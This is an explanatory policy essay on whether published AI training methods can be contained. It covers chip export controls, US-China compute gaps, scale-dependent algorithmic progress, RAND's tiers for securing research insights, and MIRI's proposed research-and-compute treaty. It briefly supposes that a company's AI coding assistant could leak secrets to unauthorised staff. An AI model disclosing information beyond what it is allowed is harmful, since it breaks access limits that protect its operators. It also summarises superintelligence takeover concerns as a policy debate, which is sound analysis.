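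A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government fears that buyers pass chips on, but it exempts many sales to American companies there.

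Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that reach China illegally, and the scale was still unknown after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in December (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026). In five US prosecutions, officials allege that smugglers relabelled goods and sent them through Southeast Asia (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). Some Chinese universities on a US blacklist also obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, 2026). Enforcement may also have been lax. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reporting that the Commerce Department deliberately ignored smuggling before it issued the November rule.

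China cannot yet make up the shortage itself. The table compares the two countries on chips and electricity. The chip estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group, and the electricity estimates come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

| Estimate for 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips from the leading designer | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) |
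| Compute of those chips, counted in H100s | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Data centre power capacity | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts |

China's data centres have more than two fifths as much power as America's, but Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

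*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that one of China's largest data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest in the United States.

These figures exaggerate the difference between the two countries, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies own or rent many of its chips. The shortage also depends on American policy. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce at home until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

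Chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier and cite two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. The controls probably do more to limit how many large models these companies can train and how many customers they can serve than to stop them from using a particular method.

### What a tenfold gain does to chip controls

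Suppose one country has 25 times as much compute as another, and someone publishes a method that makes training ten times as efficient. If both countries adopt it, the ratio between them is still 25 to 1. But the country with less compute can now train a model that would previously have taken ten times as many chips. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead after publication even when they no longer prevent a rival from developing a particular capability.

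The loss can be expressed in years. If the rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows 6.25-fold in two years and about tenfold in two and a half:

years gained = log(10) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 2.5

If a government expected chip controls to keep a rival below some level of capability for five years, it would lose half of that time once the rival used the published method.

This example assumes that the method helps everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important methods of the past decade did not. They measured a new method's gain as how much less compute it needs to match the old one, and let this saving vary with how much compute the old one used.

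The researchers first trained small transformers, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes gave less than a twofold efficiency gain. Together, the tested changes, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Adding estimates from other research for untested improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 estimated by the study behind the widely used eight-month halving time.

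To explain the difference, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold across those sizes, and extending the trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gave an advantage of 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributed another factor of 3.7, and changes that help equally at any size contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains come to roughly 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better rule, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total when it is measured logarithmically, so that every doubling counts the same.

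A new method's advantage can keep growing as compute increases. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^−a under the old method and C^−b under the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. Ignoring constants, the new method needs only C^(a/b) compute to match the old method's error at C, so it reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^(1−a/b). If a/b is 0.8, that factor grows about fourfold each time C grows a thousandfold.

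The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it comes from extending a trend far beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so small errors in the slope would change it a lot. There is also a 6.5-fold gap between their total and the earlier estimate, which better data or many small improvements might explain. Even if the exact numbers are wrong, the pattern matters for containment, because a laboratory with few chips could have read the transformer paper in 2017 and gained only a fraction of the benefit that a large company eventually did.

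*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if the developer has enough compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then have limited effect until the developer obtained more chips. Compute limits could also slow discovery, because a method that works well only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. For the same reason, a government official reviewing papers before publication might approve the most important one.

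Chip controls are much weaker against methods that make small-scale work powerful, such as the reinforcement learning that Berkeley researchers reproduced on narrow tasks for less than $30. Gundlach and colleagues did not test such methods, but they cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much compute for initial training, although these models cost more to run. A developer who starts from someone else's model weights gets much of this gain without paying for the initial training.

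Some methods, including DeepSeek's, are useful for both large and small models. Chip controls could limit who repeats R1-Zero's training on a very large model without much affecting a student who trains a small one.

The eight-month halving time is an average dominated by large models. At the smallest scales, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from hardware over the same period. A small laboratory's computing needs may fall much more slowly than the average suggests, until someone publishes a method that works well on a few chips.

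### Data, people and weights

Governments have little control over training data because so much of it comes from the public web. They can protect private collections, but a rival can often find a substitute. Gundlach and colleagues report that most of the older public web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, though a tenfold gain was claimed for the best new one. A method like DeepSeek's mainly needs problems with checkable answers, which are even easier to find.

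A model's answers are also valuable training data. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about China's AI industry, Chinese companies have trained their own models on answers from American ones, and US developers moved to block this in November 2026. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but it cannot easily tell whether an ordinary-looking customer is collecting answers for a rival. If a model's weights are open, anyone can use its answers.

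Skilled people are scarcer, and a government can restrict their travel, refuse visas to foreign researchers or require security clearances, as the NSA's draft rules on cryptography would. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, but they rated this without considering whether a democracy would accept it. Such measures make most sense while only a few people understand a method. After publication, any competent team can learn it, and if a country makes life difficult for foreign researchers, they may leave to work for its competitors.

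A government could also restrict the weights of models trained with the method, but the United States has recently loosened such controls. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 chip rule formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. The Commerce Department could still send a company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

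A developer cannot recall weights it has already released. Engineers have proposed models that run only on approved hardware, or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. Either would let a developer release weights and keep some control over their use, but Barnett and colleagues give both ideas their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototype exists.

### Engineering details that were never published

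A paper seldom contains everything its authors know, and other researchers lost time because of gaps in DeepSeek's paper. Unpublished details can therefore still slow a competitor, if the company can keep them secret.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider four properties that affect how hard it is to keep an insight secret: how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can detect it. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a trick that fits into a few sentences, especially if few employees have access to all of the code. Outsiders may be unable to detect a subtle change to training, but the basic idea of a reasoning model was obvious to anyone who used one.

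The RAND team consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways in which an insight could leak. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at conferences or social events, former staff, and recruits planted by a foreign government. They thought that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems. A company's AI coding assistant might also reveal information to an employee who should not have it.

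The study describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Basic monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Professional hacker making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group or disgruntled employee | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research |
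| 4 | Leading state hackers | Review of employees' publications, strict travel policies |
| 5 | A state's highest-priority operation | Vetted staff, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The fourth and fifth would change how a company works and might require government help. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years, so the study advises companies that might need these levels to start planning now. It does not recommend which insights to keep secret. Each company has to decide that before release by weighing an insight's potential for harm against the benefits of sharing it and the chance that someone else will find it.

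One weakness is that formal review of publications begins only at level four, although the experts named conference presentations among the main risks. A company that stopped at level three could encrypt every laptop and still let an employee present the method at a conference.

### Proposals to restrict the research itself

Some researchers want governments to stop dangerous methods from being developed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed recent plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that believes AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Under the plan, the United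 States and China would lead a coalition that limits both compute and research, possibly for decades.

The agreement would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take two to four years to perform 10^24 calculations, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

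MIRI wants global participation because it expects a pause by one country to achieve little. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

MIRI gives three reasons for restricting research as well as chips. The first is gradual progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, inspectors must monitor ever smaller groups of chips. At that rate, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous. The second is the risk of a sudden advance that undermines the limits without warning. The third is the risk that researchers find an alternative to deep learning, today's dominant method, that needs far less compute.

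The findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken the argument from gradual progress. If most past gains depended on large scale, a strict limit on compute would slow further gains without a ban on research, and small groups of chips would become dangerous more slowly than MIRI's average implies. The other two arguments are harder to dismiss because they concern methods that would work on little hardware, which are also the methods that chip controls handle worst.

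### How inspectors would detect forbidden research

Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a researcher can develop a new method with a notebook and a few processors. To detect such work, MIRI would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and rewards or protection for whistleblowers. It thinks this is feasible because so few people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, but that check would miss work done on 16 or fewer chips.

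An inspector could not easily prove that a researcher had stopped thinking about a subject. Barnett and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, list surveillance of researchers' computers as a possible measure, but say it would take significant effort to implement. They suggest that developers also instruct AI models to refuse to help with such research. This might work for models that run as a service, but not for those with open weights.

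### Objections to a research ban

MIRI concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It promises exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars but admits that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. Governments would have trouble defining the ban's scope, just as Congress would with a law to classify AI research. A narrow definition might miss the case that worries MIRI most, an unexpected method. In the United States, the ban would also face the presumption against prior restraints.

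A ban could also hinder research on AI safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made language models more useful and better at following their developers' intentions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of an insight that would have given a rival a lasting advantage. To stop such advances in capability, a regulator would have had to forbid a technique that also improved safety.

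Some critics would prefer a short pause, after which more advanced AI systems could help solve the safety problems. MIRI replies that such systems might be untrustworthy, and that relying on them would be a gamble with enormous stakes. This is a serious concern, but a halt would still prevent researchers from testing their ideas on stronger models, even as it gave them more time to study existing ones.

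The agreement would also let officials track chips and researchers and approve training runs, and an authoritarian government could use these powers against its opponents. MIRI acknowledges this danger but considers the alternative worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. It proposes narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries.

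Whether that answer is convincing depends on how likely superintelligence is in the near future. People who expect it within a few years may accept intrusive controls to prevent it, but those who expect it much later, or not at all, would be giving up privacy and scientific freedom to prevent something that may never happen.

Barnett and colleagues describe another plan that might avoid much of the surveillance, a worldwide halt to AI chip production. Rival states could verify the halt fairly easily because advanced chip factories are large, few and fragile. Barnett and colleagues think a ban on algorithmic research would help but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. The halt's effect would depend on how soon it started, because every chip sold before then could still run published methods.
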